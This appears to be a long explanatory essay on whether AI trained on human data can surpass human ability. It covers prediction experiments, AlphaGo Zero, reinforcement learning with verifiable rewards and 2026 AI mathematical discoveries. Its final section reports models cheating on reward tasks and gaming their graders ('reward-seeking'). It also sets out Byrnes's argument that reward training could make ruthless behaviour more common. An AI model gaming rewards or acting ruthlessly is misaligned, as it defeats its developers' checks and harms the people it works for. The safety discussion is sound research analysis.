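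Sutton has restated the argument several times since, including in Dwarkesh Patel's *Richard Sutton*, a podcast interview from September 2025. He said that language models can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. He also said that they have no goal and get no feedback in normal use on whether they said the right thing. Patel replied that imitation gives a model a reasonable starting point, from which it gets some answers right and can learn from experience, as models had done on the way to gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton answered that mathematics is different, because a system can compute the consequences of mathematical assumptions but has to observe the consequences of actions in the physical world. He added that starting from human knowledge need not be bad in principle but had always turned out badly in practice.

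By June 2026 Sutton was directing the criticism at generative AI that can't evaluate its output, according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*. In this account, discovery requires a system to generate variations, evaluate them and keep the good ones. A model that only generates can produce something new but has no way to check whether it is good. Sutton counted AlphaProof, which searches for formal proofs, and the programming system Claude Code among the systems "capable of true creativity and true discovery" because they have such an evaluation loop.

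This is a large concession. Claude Code uses a language model that first learned from human text, so starting that way evidently doesn't rule out discovery. Yet in a speech the following month, Sutton again said that learning from static human data had reached its limit and could not generate new knowledge (金, 2026, *强化学习之父*, in the Chinese outlet Yicai). The two statements are compatible only if the second is about imitation without any evaluation.

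### Predicting can be harder than writing

The author of a murder mystery can choose the murderer first and plant the clues afterwards. A reader trying to name the murderer before the detective does has to work backwards from the clues. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, used this example in 2019 to argue that a model that can predict the murderer's name must have worked out who did it. Finzi and colleagues quote his example to show that prediction can require an inference that the author never had to make.

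Still, a model might guess the culprit's name from the habits of the genre, for instance by suspecting the least likely character. Training also does little to reward a better guess. With eight equally plausible suspects, knowing the name saves three bits. A model that loses four bits per token, as some of the small models described earlier did, loses about 400,000 bits over an 80,000-word novel. The example therefore shows what perfect prediction would require, but it doesn't show that ordinary training teaches a model to solve mysteries.

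Finzi and colleagues built two artificial versions of the problem, in which they could calculate how well a model should do if it makes the inference. In one, a program starts with a random row of 32 cells and applies rule 30 four times. Rule 30 is the cellular automaton whose output looked most random in their earlier tests. The program then deletes h cells from a copy of the starting row, and the model is given that copy and has to predict the final row. Computing the final row is easy for the program, because it has the whole starting row and needs only 4 × 32 = 128 look-ups.

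The model has to consider 2^h ways of filling the gap. It could run each candidate through the rule and discard those that don't fit as the cells of the final row appear one by one. Its total surprise while identifying the right candidate would be h bits, and after that it could predict the rest of the row with certainty. The models' loss converged to h bits, but the computing power they needed grew exponentially with h. With ten missing cells, trying every candidate would take 1,024 × 128 look-ups, or about 131,000. Finzi and colleagues consider the results consistent with a search of this kind, though the loss alone isn't enough to prove that the models work this way. The estimated epiplexity also rose when a few cells were missing, which suggests that the models had learned more than the rule.

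The other experiment used Markov chains, in which the probability of each symbol depends only on the symbol before it. A program made a random table of these probabilities for eight symbols and used it to generate a sequence of 512 symbols. The model received the table with the entries for h of the eight symbols removed. It could look up the remaining probabilities but had to estimate the missing ones from the sequence so far. For example, if B had followed D six times out of eight, B would be a good guess after the next D.

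The program only reads its table and never estimates a probability from examples. Yet when part of the table was missing, the models first learned to use the entries they had and later learned to estimate the missing ones. Their final loss matched the theoretical value for a model that does both. Epiplexity was higher when the models needed both methods than when the table was complete or entirely missing.

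In both experiments, training on a simple program's output taught a model a skill that the program didn't have. Finzi and colleagues haven't proved it, but they think there is probably no fixed limit on how much longer the best predictor can be than the program that generated its data, even if the predictor has more time to run.

Neither experiment involved human writing, and the program always had information that the model lacked. But human writers often have such information too. A chemist who reports that a mixture turned blue only has to look at it, whereas a model that predicts the word "blue" has to anticipate the reaction. Predicting weather records, match reports and drug trial results likewise takes more skill than writing them down.

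This weakens Sutton's contrast between predicting what people say and predicting what will happen, because people often write about what happened. A model still might not learn to forecast, because the inference may take too much computing power, as it did with rule 30 when many cells were missing, or because the text before the result may contain too little evidence.

### Doing better than any one author

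The ceiling argument also depends on treating human ability as one person's ability. Different people know different things, and some conclusions need facts that no single author has put together. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that some medical papers described fish oil as making blood less viscous, while others described unusually viscous blood in people with Raynaud's syndrome, which restricts circulation to the fingers and toes. The two groups of papers rarely cited each other. Swanson proposed fish oil as a treatment, and a small trial later found some benefit.

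A language model trained on both groups of papers has the information needed to make the same inference, and its training data covers far more than any researcher has read. But a model that only imitates that data is unlikely to draw the conclusion, because nobody in the data had written it. Someone has to ask the right question, or the model has to search for such connections.

In a March 2023 interview with Patel, Sutskever suggested asking a model what a person with great insight, wisdom and capability would do. Such a person may not exist, but a good enough predictor has learned how people's characteristics affect their behaviour, and it might be able to extrapolate. Sutskever expected this to work "to a pretty decent degree", though not indefinitely. In a November 2025 interview with Patel, he said that models might generalise inadequately, which could help explain why they do better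 on tests than in real use. Predicting the behaviour of an imaginary genius would be a particularly demanding kind of generalisation.

A model can also gain by cancelling out individual people's mistakes. Suppose that 40% of players find the best move in a chess position, while the rest split evenly between six bad moves. A perfect predictor gives the best move a probability of 40% and each bad move 10%. If it samples a move from these probabilities, it does as well as the average player. With the same predictions, it would find the best move every time by always choosing the most probable one.

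Edwin Zhang and colleagues demonstrated this in 2024 with models trained on online chess games. Models trained only on games by players rated up to 1,000 or up to 1,300 reached a rating of about 1,500 when they chose their most probable moves. A model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass them, which the researchers attributed to a lack of diversity in its data. Ordinary chess programs had been far stronger for decades, so the study matters as evidence about imitation.

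Choosing the most probable move only helps when people make different mistakes. If 60% of players make the same mistake, a model that picks the most common move will make it every time. Nearly all experts can share a mistake, as physicists did in earlier centuries, and following the majority of their books would not have corrected it.

### Imitating people who keep learning

A model could beat every individual author at many tasks and still be unable to build a new field of knowledge. People who start a field form new concepts over years of work and use them to form others, and their brains change throughout. An ordinary language model's parameters stay fixed once training ends, so anything it learns afterwards has to fit into its context, the text it can currently read.

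Continual learning is learning that continues for as long as a system is in use. Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026) write in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* that researchers now largely treat it as a problem of managing the context. Sceptics object that keeping track of information is different from acquiring new ways of thinking. Someone who has never studied medicine can't practise it the day after being given a shelf of medical textbooks.

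Some of these sceptics also argue that imitation can't give a model the ability to learn continually. Suppose a program learns a video game from scratch over a million steps, and a transformer, the usual type of network in a language model, trains on the record of all those steps. Developers then fix the transformer's parameters and let it play on from where the record ends. Will it keep improving?

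With unlimited computing power, an ideal imitator could consider every possible program, find the learning algorithm that produced the record, and run it further. A real transformer can't search that widely. The temporary values it calculates while reading would also have to reproduce the changes that the original program made to its parameters over millions of steps. The sceptics therefore expect it to play about as well as the program it copied and then stop improving. They think the only practical way to find out what a learner can do after a million more steps is to run it for those steps, which is no longer imitation.

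The depth of the network adds a further limit, because a transformer processes each token in a fixed number of layers. Only a limited number of steps can build on one another before it produces the next token, and some subjects need a long chain of them. In linear algebra, for example, a student can't understand eigenvectors without first understanding matrices and how to multiply them. The sceptics propose removing all linear algebra from a model's training data, putting a textbook on the subject in its context, and asking it to extend the subject. They expect it to fail, but this is a prediction, not an experimental result.

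Defenders of language models reply that a chain of thought gets around the fixed depth, because every token the model writes goes back in at the first layer. A model could work out what a matrix is, write down an explanation, and build on it later. The sceptics answer that the model would find its own notes as hard to understand as the textbook. That seems too strong, because a model could write notes that relate the new idea to concepts it already has, and reinforcement learning on long tasks would favour models that write notes they can use. It is much less clear whether this could sustain years of work in a new field.

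Researchers also disagree about how much a model can learn within its context. De Wynter (2026) argues in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* that in-context learning is learning in the mathematical sense, but that the model relies on prior knowledge and the examples in the prompt and doesn't explicitly encode what it observes. Kang, Wang and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *In-Context Learning can Perform Continual Learning Like Humans*.

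*Algorithm distillation*, which DeepMind researchers introduced in 2022, is a closer test of the sceptics' claim. They trained a transformer on records of reinforcement learning programs improving at simple tasks. With its parameters fixed, the transformer then improved at new, similar tasks in fewer attempts than the original programs needed. But it may have learned from the records what good play looks like, so that it only had to recognise which task it faced. A more decisive experiment would use records that end while the programs were still improving. If the transformer then played much better than the best play in its training data, it would have learned how to improve at a task from experience.

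*Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms* provides some evidence against the broader claim, made by some sceptics, that no training method can teach a fixed network to learn continually. In its experiments, networks trained to develop their own methods of continual learning largely avoided forgetting an earlier task when they learned a new one within the context. However, the training directly rewarded good performance on both old and new tasks, so the networks didn't acquire the ability by imitating a learner.

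Even if the sceptics are right about imitation, the obstacle they describe comes from fixed parameters, not human data. A transformer trained only on DNA or on games between programs would face it too. Developers can also get around it by checking a model's new results and training its successor on the good ones. A series of models can then build up knowledge that no single model could have developed in its context.

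Sutton wants systems to keep learning from their own experience instead of leaving new learning to a successor. He and a former student, Khurram Javed, have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that do this continuously. Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* describes their "big world hypothesis", that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator. If they are right, an agent's picture of the world is always an approximation that needs updating, and any fixed collection of data will eventually fall short, whether people wrote it or instruments recorded it.

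## How much of what reinforcement learning finds is new

The best evidence that a system can learn from its own experience, without human examples, comes from board games. In 2017 DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go from the rules and from games against itself. An earlier program, AlphaGo, beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, but it had first been trained to imitate moves from human games.

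### Go without human games

AlphaGo Zero combines a neural network with a search procedure. For any position, the network gives each move a probability, p, and estimates who will win, v. The network starts with random parameters, and training repeats four steps:

1. Before each move, the search runs 1,600 simulations of how play might continue, using the network to choose which lines to explore. This gives improved move probabilities, π.
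2. The program draws a move from π, changes sides and carries on until the game ends.
3. The rules determine the result, z, which is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss.
4. Training adjusts the network to bring v closer to z and p closer to π.

Apart from a small penalty on large parameters, step 4 minimises:

(z − v)² − Σ π log p

The second term is a kind of imitation in which the network copies its own search. The search looks further ahead than the network can alone, so copying it improves the network, which then improves the next search.

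After three days and 4.9 million games of training, AlphaGo Zero won all 100 games against the version that had played Lee. It found many of the standard corner sequences that people had developed over centuries, and later came to prefer variations that were new to people. Human beginners soon learn about "ladders", a simple way of chasing and capturing stones, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in training.

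A larger version of AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185 on the Elo scale, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. Huang and Lin's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* credits removing human games with raising the rating from about 3,700 to over 5,000. DeepMind's figures suggest a smaller effect. AlphaGo Master, which used the same learning algorithm and type of network but started from human games and some hand-designed inputs, had already reached 4,858. Leaving out the human games and hand-designed inputs therefore accounts for only about 330 points of the rise.

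AlphaZero extended the method to chess and the Japanese game shogi. It overtook Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs, after four hours of training, though DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips to generate the training games. In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6.

Board games suit this method because a program can simulate them exactly and with little computation, and the rules determine who won. Self-play also provides a useful signal from the start, because even two players who move at random produce a winner, and the program can learn which moves worked slightly better. By contrast, a program that writes symbols at random will practically never prove a theorem, so a proof checker would reject all its attempts and it would have nothing to learn from.

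### Reinforcement learning after pretraining

Language models get around this problem by starting with what they learned from human text. In January 2025, DeepSeek described DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that had no human solutions to imitate during its reasoning training. Automatic checks rewarded correct answers and the right format. Its first-attempt accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong American school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. But people had written the problems, and the base model had already trained on 14.8 trillion tokens.

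*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) removed the human problems as well. One model both proposes tasks and solves them. It writes a short program and an input, and a computer runs the program to find the output. The model then sees part of this material and has to work out the rest, for example by predicting the output or writing a program that fits several inputs and outputs. If it solves a proposed task in a share s of its attempts, the reward for proposing that task is:

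1 − s if s is above 0, and 0 otherwise

A task that the model solves a quarter of the time receives a reward of 0.75, while an impossible task receives none. This encourages difficult tasks that the model can sometimes solve.

Training this way raised average scores across tests of programming and mathematics by 5.7 points for a coding model with 3 billion parameters, 10.2 points for one with 7 billion, and 13.2 points for one with 14 billion. The "zero" in the title refers only to this stage of training, since all three models had already learned from huge amounts of human text and code. The larger models gained more, which suggests that the method builds on what pretraining supplied.

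### A company that plans to omit human data

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo Zero work, wants to remove pretraining too. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* reports that he left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence in London. Huang and Lin, whose firm Sequoia Capital co-led the company's first funding round, describe the plan as reinforcement learning with no pretraining or human data.

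The company has ample resources to try this. It raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*). In June it chose Google Cloud to provide its computing power (Stanciuc, 2026, *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*). By September it had hired six senior people with the title of cofounder. Huang and Lin's post describes an ambition but gives no results from a system trained this way.

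Three of the new cofounders worked with Silver on AlphaStar, which beat top players at the video game StarCraft II. AlphaStar shows how hard it may be to leave out human examples. StarCraft also has exact rules and a clear winner, but players have roughly 10²⁶ possible actions at each step, and a game lasts thousands of steps. DeepMind therefore first trained AlphaStar to imitate 971,000 human games. Versions that learned without those games were far weaker because they rarely found a sensible strategy by chance.

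Huang and Lin suggest that a system like Ineffable's could rediscover language, science and mathematics. This is plausible in principle for much of mathematics, but agents that invented a language would not arrive at English, which is a human convention. People would still build the environment and, as Kahn notes about reinforcement learning generally, choose the reward.

### New solutions or better odds

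RLVR clearly makes language models more likely to solve a problem on the first attempt. Researchers disagree about whether it also teaches them to solve problems that were previously beyond them. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after RLVR using pass@k, the share of problems with at least one correct answer in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability q, its chance of at least one success is:

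1 − (1 − q)^k

Training can raise the share of problems a model solves in one attempt while lowering the share it solves in many. For example, a base model might solve each of two problems in 5% of attempts, while the trained model solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second. With one attempt at each problem, the trained model solves 45% on average and the base model 5%. With 128 attempts at each, the base model almost certainly solves both problems, while the trained model solves only the first.

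Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, RLVR raised first-attempt accuracy from 23.8% to 28.1%. After 128 attempts, however, the original model had solved about 50% of the problems and the trained one 42.8%. For a 7-billion-parameter model, they also counted which mathematics problems each version solved at least once:

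| Solved by | AIME 2024, 1,024 attempts | MATH500, 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Both versions | 63.3% | 92.4% |
| Only the base model | 13.3% | 3.6% |
| Only the trained model | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| Neither | 23.3% | 3.0% |

The trained model's correct solutions usually already had a fairly high probability under the base model. By contrast, distillation from a stronger model did extend the range of problems a model could solve. Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR, as developers then practised it, mostly made models more likely to produce good solutions that they could already produce.

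The AIME column covers only 30 problems, so 13.3% is four of them. Some correct answers may also be lucky guesses, because AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999 and 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues read some of the solutions to hard problems and found valid reasoning for most of them. But *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a different result. When another model checked the reasoning as well as the answer, the RLVR-trained model kept its lead on recent AIME problems at up to 1,024 attempts.

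Longer training may also matter. *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia, 2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems, including mathematics, code, science questions and logic puzzles. On some puzzles the starting model failed even with 256 attempts, while the trained model succeeded every time. The largest gains came on tasks where the starting model was weak. On some mathematics tasks where it was already strong, training reduced the number of problems the model could solve given many attempts, as Yue and colleagues had found. The starting model had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, so it was not a base model.

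A model may be able to solve a problem even if it fails 256 times. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row. For long solutions, even a model that can produce every step may never succeed. Suppose a puzzle takes 20 correct steps and the model gets each one right 10% of the time. Its chance of solving the puzzle is 10⁻²⁰, far too low to detect by sampling. If training raises the success rate to 95% per step, the chance becomes 36%, though the model has learned no new kind of step.

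A skill that no feasible amount of sampling could have revealed is new for practical purposes, even if it consists of familiar steps. Some researchers hesitate to call it new because the model already had some tiny chance of producing it before training. But the same reasoning would rule out AlphaGo Zero's discoveries, since a program that plays random legal moves has some tiny chance of playing any superhuman game, and nobody would say that such a program already had the skill.

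Two controlled experiments support this view. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) taught a model a set of text-changing functions with meaningless names, so that pretraining couldn't have taught it how to combine them. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on tasks that applied two functions in a row. Its accuracy on longer combinations, which it had not trained on, rose from nearly zero to about 30% for three functions and 15% for four. Supervised fine-tuning on correct solutions to the same tasks did not have this effect.

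The other experiment began with programming puzzles that a model had failed in all 128 attempts. An all-or-nothing reward is useless here because every attempt gets the same score. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) first gave partial credit for each test that a program passed, and later rewarded only complete solutions. After a long period with almost no success, accuracy jumped to nearly 100% on some types of puzzle. So when a model can't yet produce a solution, a checker that gives partial credit is more useful than one that rewards only complete solutions.

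### How much of the ability comes from imitation

Even if RLVR can teach new skills, imitative learning may supply far more of what a model can do. Some researchers make this argument by counting "bits of selection", a measure of how much each training stage raises the probability of success. In a made-up example, a model with random parameters has a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of completing a task. Pretraining raises this to 0.1%, and RLVR raises it to 90%:

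Pretraining: log₂(10⁻³ / 10⁻¹⁰⁰) ≈ 322 bits

RLVR: log₂(0.9 / 10⁻³) ≈ 10 bits

The small amount of feedback in RLVR supports the same conclusion. A checker that only accepts or rejects an attempt provides at most one bit of information, and on average only about 0.011 bits if the model succeeds once in a thousand attempts. That feedback may cover an attempt 10,000 tokens long, whereas in pretraining every token provides feedback. RLVR can therefore use a large share of a developer's computing power and still contribute a tiny share of the information in the finished model.

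Experiments on base models also suggest that much of the ability exists before RLVR. In *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025), Karan and Du improved a base model's answers without training it, using a slower sampling method that favours whole solutions to which the model assigns high probability. Its accuracy on MATH500 rose from 49.6% to 74.8%, compared with 78.5% for a version trained with reinforcement learning. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025), Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues adjusted a base model's internal activity at about 12% of tokens, using a reasoning model to determine when to trigger steps such as checking or backtracking. This closed up to 91% of the gap between the two models on mathematics tests. On this evidence, RLVR mainly teaches a model when to use strategies it already has.

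One objection is that some bits matter more than others. Pretraining gives a model an enormous number of facts, such as which pastry a bakery is known for, and most have no effect on how well it reasons. A general method can be very short by comparison. A complete reinforcement learning algorithm can fit in a few hundred lines of code, yet running it can greatly change what a model can do.

The count also depends heavily on the starting point. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a model that chooses tokens at random produces a particular 20-token answer with probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰, so most of the 322 bits would come from learning to produce anything like language. If the starting model already wrote fluent English but knew no mathematics, and found the answer once in ten billion attempts, pretraining on mathematics would contribute only 23 bits. These numbers are also made up, but they show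 that "322 against 10" doesn't measure relative importance. The argument does show why RLVR would be hopeless for most language tasks without pretraining.

Laboratories can also combine reinforcement learning with imitation. They can have a person give a model hints until it solves a problem, then remove the hints and train the model on the solution. They can also shorten a long successful attempt and use it as a training example, or train specialised models and distil them into one. If one company's model discovers a solution through RLVR and another company's model learns it by imitation, the second model's ability depends on both methods. Such combinations make it artificial to treat each training stage's contribution as a separate amount.

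*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation of how reinforcement learning can help so much with so little new information. The paper studies training in which a reward model learns from data and then grades a language model's attempts. By the data processing inequality, the reward model cannot add information to that data. Of the explanations the paper tests, the best supported is that checking an answer is often simpler than producing one. When it is simpler, a reward model can learn to check from relatively little data, and reinforcement learning only has to consider ways of answering that a simple checker would approve.

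The Jacobian conjecture, a problem in algebra, is an extreme example of a problem whose answer is much harder to find than to check. Its general form dates from 1939 and concerns functions built from polynomials. A counterexample is such a function that sends two different points to the same place, even though its Jacobian determinant, a measure of how the function stretches space, is the same non-zero number everywhere. Both properties are easy to check with algebra, but no one had found a function with both until the mathematician Levent Alpöge found one with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. According to SciTechDaily's *AI Helps Crack an 87-Year-Old Math Conjecture With One Tiny Formula*, the formula fits in a single social media post.

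### Discoveries in 2026

Recent discoveries are a better test than benchmark scores of whether trained models go beyond what people know. They come from complete systems, so we can't tell from them how much RLVR contributed on its own. But we can ask what was new in each discovery, whose concepts it used, and who or what checked it.

In a complex space with a finite number of dimensions greater than one, every linear transformation maps some line through the origin into itself. Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) explains that such lines help mathematicians break a transformation into simpler pieces. The invariant subspace problem concerns separable infinite-dimensional Hilbert spaces, which extend ordinary geometry to infinitely many dimensions. The question was whether every bounded linear transformation of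 such a space maps some closed subspace, other than the zero subspace and the whole space, into itself.

On December 2, 2026, Anthropic published a proof by Claude that the answer to the invariant subspace problem for Hilbert spaces is no. The new part was a transformation with no nontrivial closed invariant subspace, which Claude built as the limit of transformations on larger and larger finite spaces. Other parts were already known. According to Chip.pl's *Claude rzuca wyzwanie matematyce* (2026), the building blocks include nilpotent operators, a standard concept, which send every vector to zero if applied enough times. Per Enflo and Charles Read had also already found counterexamples in the broader class of Banach spaces.

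The proof also had a more recent source. CafeF's *AI tuyên bố giải được bài toán bế tắc hàng chục năm* (2026) reports that the idea began with a manuscript OpenAI posted in September about an easier problem, finding a transformation without a "hyperinvariant" subspace. Such a subspace must also be preserved by every transformation that commutes with the original one. Claude read the manuscript on November 5 and had a proof by November 14.

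Anthropic's researchers read the argument, and the proof checker Lean verified a formal version. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but people have to make sure that the statement expresses the original problem. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), by the group Go Check Yourself, describes an independent check of both. The group confirmed that the statement was about Hilbert spaces, and three separate programs accepted the proof. The theorem is false without the condition that the subspace be closed, and Lean rejected the proof when the group removed that condition. The result contradicts two preprints from 2023, one of them by Enflo.

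In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related papers. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* says that the model had tried about 4,000 problems and that a typical result took computing power equal to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the manuscripts include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in computer science and a solution to the free group factor problem, open since the 1940s.

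People came up with these famous questions and the definitions behind them, but the answers and arguments were new. It is harder to tell how much the model developed its own intermediate concepts, because OpenAI released summaries of its reasoning for only ten groups of results. Nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. But OpenAI did not publish the prompts, so outsiders can't see whether they contained hints about which method to use. Lean checked many of the proofs, and OpenAI acknowledged that some of the others could contain mistakes.

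The human role is clearer in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge steered the project towards a promising approach, and that Claude then made technical advances involving some mathematics he had not mastered. The original formal proof had about 17 million lines. Infobae's *Un matemático de Anthropic usó Claude para demostrar la hipótesis de Riemann* (2026) reports that a version of about 76,000 lines followed five days later.

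These results show that systems built on human text can go well beyond the answers in that text. They do so in fields where people have already developed a rich set of concepts. According to la diaria's *Ernesto Sábato, la inteligencia artificial y la matemática* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao has noted that AI relies on definitions and theories that people refined over centuries.

How easily experts understand a proof is only a rough guide to how far it departs from human concepts. A proof might be hard to follow because it uses unfamiliar ideas or because it contains a huge number of familiar steps. The mathematician Cătălin Badea published an explanation of the invariant subspace proof within days, but la diaria reports that nobody fully understands OpenAI's 166-page solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow.

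In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had found an unusual pattern in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria. Anthropic's biologists had asked Claude to look for interesting new examples of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 950 agents searched for 21 hours, picked out 3,500 of these enzymes and narrowed them to 20. One agent found a repeating DNA sequence next to the gene for an odd-looking enzyme, an arrangement that resembles the bacterial system behind CRISPR gene editing.

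People did not write the DNA, but the agents used human ideas to decide what was interesting in it, including the concept of a reverse transcriptase and the comparison with CRISPR. The enzyme was already known. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* reports that Anthropic claimed to have discovered only the repeats beside it and the possibility that they were part of an unknown system.

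Even that may not have been new. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had studied the system for four years and had shared unpublished findings with Claude while using it for their work. He said Anthropic might have trained later models on those findings. According to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team had no access to them. If so, Claude independently found what Mestre's group already knew. If the findings did reach the model, it may have partly recalled them, and only a record of its training data could rule this out.

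Anyone with the DNA sequences can check that the repeats exist. Finding out what the system does requires laboratory experiments, because no database or proof checker can establish it. Such experiments are slower than running Lean and can fail for reasons unrelated to the hypothesis. When Anthropic announced the system, its researchers had not yet found out what it does.

### Whether a verifier is enough

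Some people expect RLVR to master any subject in which a computer can check the results, even one far from anything people have thought about. This hypothesis is still open. AlphaGo Zero supports it for one type of game. The mathematical discoveries don't test it, because the models that made them had been trained on human mathematics and were working on problems that people had posed.

*Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (Poesia, Broman and colleagues, 2024) trained a small language model from random parameters, giving it only the axioms of a subject such as arithmetic or group theory. The model proposed statements, tried to prove them, and learned from the results to propose harder ones that it could still prove. It also became better at proving textbook theorems that it had never seen. The model could learn without pretraining because the system allowed only well-formed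 statements and valid proof steps, and some statements were easy enough to prove by chance. But the theorems were elementary, and people had chosen the axioms.

In a subject without any human concepts, a system would also have to invent its own. A proof checker can check whether a proof is valid, but not whether a definition is worth introducing. Mathematicians may use a good definition for decades before its full value becomes clear. A system could still learn to form useful concepts if they led to more accepted proofs, much as AlphaGo Zero had to recognise useful patterns on the board to win. But an accept-or-reject signal helps less when a concept takes longer to become useful.

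Progress in mathematics is also weak evidence about progress in subjects that lack fast, automatic checks. According to Infobae, Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, argues that advances in tasks with automatic evaluation do not carry over to those that need real-world experiments. The CRISPR-like finding partly supports this, because the agents couldn't determine the system's function from the sequences alone.

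Researchers could test the hypothesis more directly by generating sets of axioms that nobody has studied and training two networks on them with the same proof checker, one pretrained on human text and one starting from random parameters. If both eventually proved equally difficult theorems, human text would have provided only a faster start. If only the pretrained network progressed beyond simple results, it would be using something from human text that applies even to subjects people have never written about.

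## Does learning from humans make a model safer?

Training a model with automatic checks can take it beyond what people know, but doesn't make it care about people. Some researchers think this limit is the best reason to value human data. They argue that a model that imitates people behaves roughly as people do, while a model trained by reward does whatever earns the most reward, even if no decent person would do it. If they're right, a model should be safer the more of its ability comes from human data.

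### How reward could dilute human traits

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes set out a detailed version of this argument in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025). Pretraining turns observation directly into behaviour. A model that sees people write a certain word in a certain context becomes more likely to write that word there itself. Byrnes points out that people learn differently. Someone who sees Ahmed queue for ice cream and get it learns how to get ice cream, but will join the queue only if they want some.

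A model that imitates human behaviour also picks up human habits and apparent motives. People rarely write something kind as part of an elaborate plot, so a model that imitates kind writing probably isn't plotting either. A system that learned only from reward would not have this starting point. Byrnes expects such a system to treat people like any other complicated mechanism in its surroundings, and to be kind to them only when that benefits it.

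Most language models learn by both methods, and Byrnes thinks RLVR gradually dilutes what they learned from people. He divides a model's behaviour into three types: kind behaviour that would stay kind in all circumstances, kind behaviour that would turn ruthless given a good opportunity, and incoherent or unpleasant behaviour. Suppose pretraining produces 57% of the first type, 3% of the second and 40% of the third. Training on human ratings then removes the third type. Raters can't tell the first two apart, so both grow, to 95% and 5%, and their ratio stays at 19 to 1.

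RLVR rewards success, however the model achieves it. Suppose that ruthless behaviour succeeds twice as often as considerate behaviour, and that each round of training makes each kind more common in proportion to its success. After n rounds, the ratio of considerate to ruthless behaviour is:

19 × (1/2)^n

After five rounds, the ratio of non-ruthless to ruthless behaviour is about 0.6, so 63% of the behaviour is ruthless. If both kinds succeed equally often, the ratio never changes. These invented numbers illustrate that dilution depends on how much more often ruthless behaviour succeeds at the training tasks. Byrnes describes this as an exchange rate, because developers gain competence but make the ratio worse. Early RLVR tasks had bugs that let models succeed by cheating, and fixing them should reduce how much the ratio worsens for a given gain in competence. He does not know whether developers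 can avoid worsening it altogether.

Byrnes attributed about 99% of what language models could do in 2025 to imitation. On this view, little of their ability has come from reward, yet they already cheat on some tasks. People who share his view consider this a bad sign because developers are using more and more reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

Reward can teach a model the wrong lesson. OpenAI compares this to an image classifier that learns to recognise which hospital took an X-ray instead of the signs of disease. Similarly, a model can learn to work out what its grader rewards and pursue that, which OpenAI calls reward-seeking.

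But on Byrnes's own account of people, reward doesn't have to produce ruthlessness. He thinks the human brain also learns competent behaviour by reinforcement, from innate rewards for things like food and company, yet many people are kind. In most people, some of these rewards make kindness and following social norms feel good in themselves. Byrnes is trying to find out how to give a machine similar rewards, which he considers an unsolved problem. If someone solved it, a system could be safe without imitating people.

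### Adjusting rewards through feedback

Silver and Sutton, who want systems to learn mainly from experience, have a simpler proposal, in which a neural network would calculate the reward from the system's interactions with its user and environment. If the user asked to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and number of steps. The user would also report how satisfied they were, and this feedback would change how the network combines the measurements. The system would learn mostly from the measurements, guided by a small amount of human feedback. In 2018, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* had already proposed learning a reward function from a user's feedback and then training a system to pursue it.

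Silver and Sutton think that learning from experience could make systems safer in some ways. A system could notice that its behaviour was distressing people and change it. If a factory's system started making far too many paperclips, signs of human concern could change its reward before it used up the Earth's resources. Real experiments also take time, which might slow down AI systems that improve themselves.

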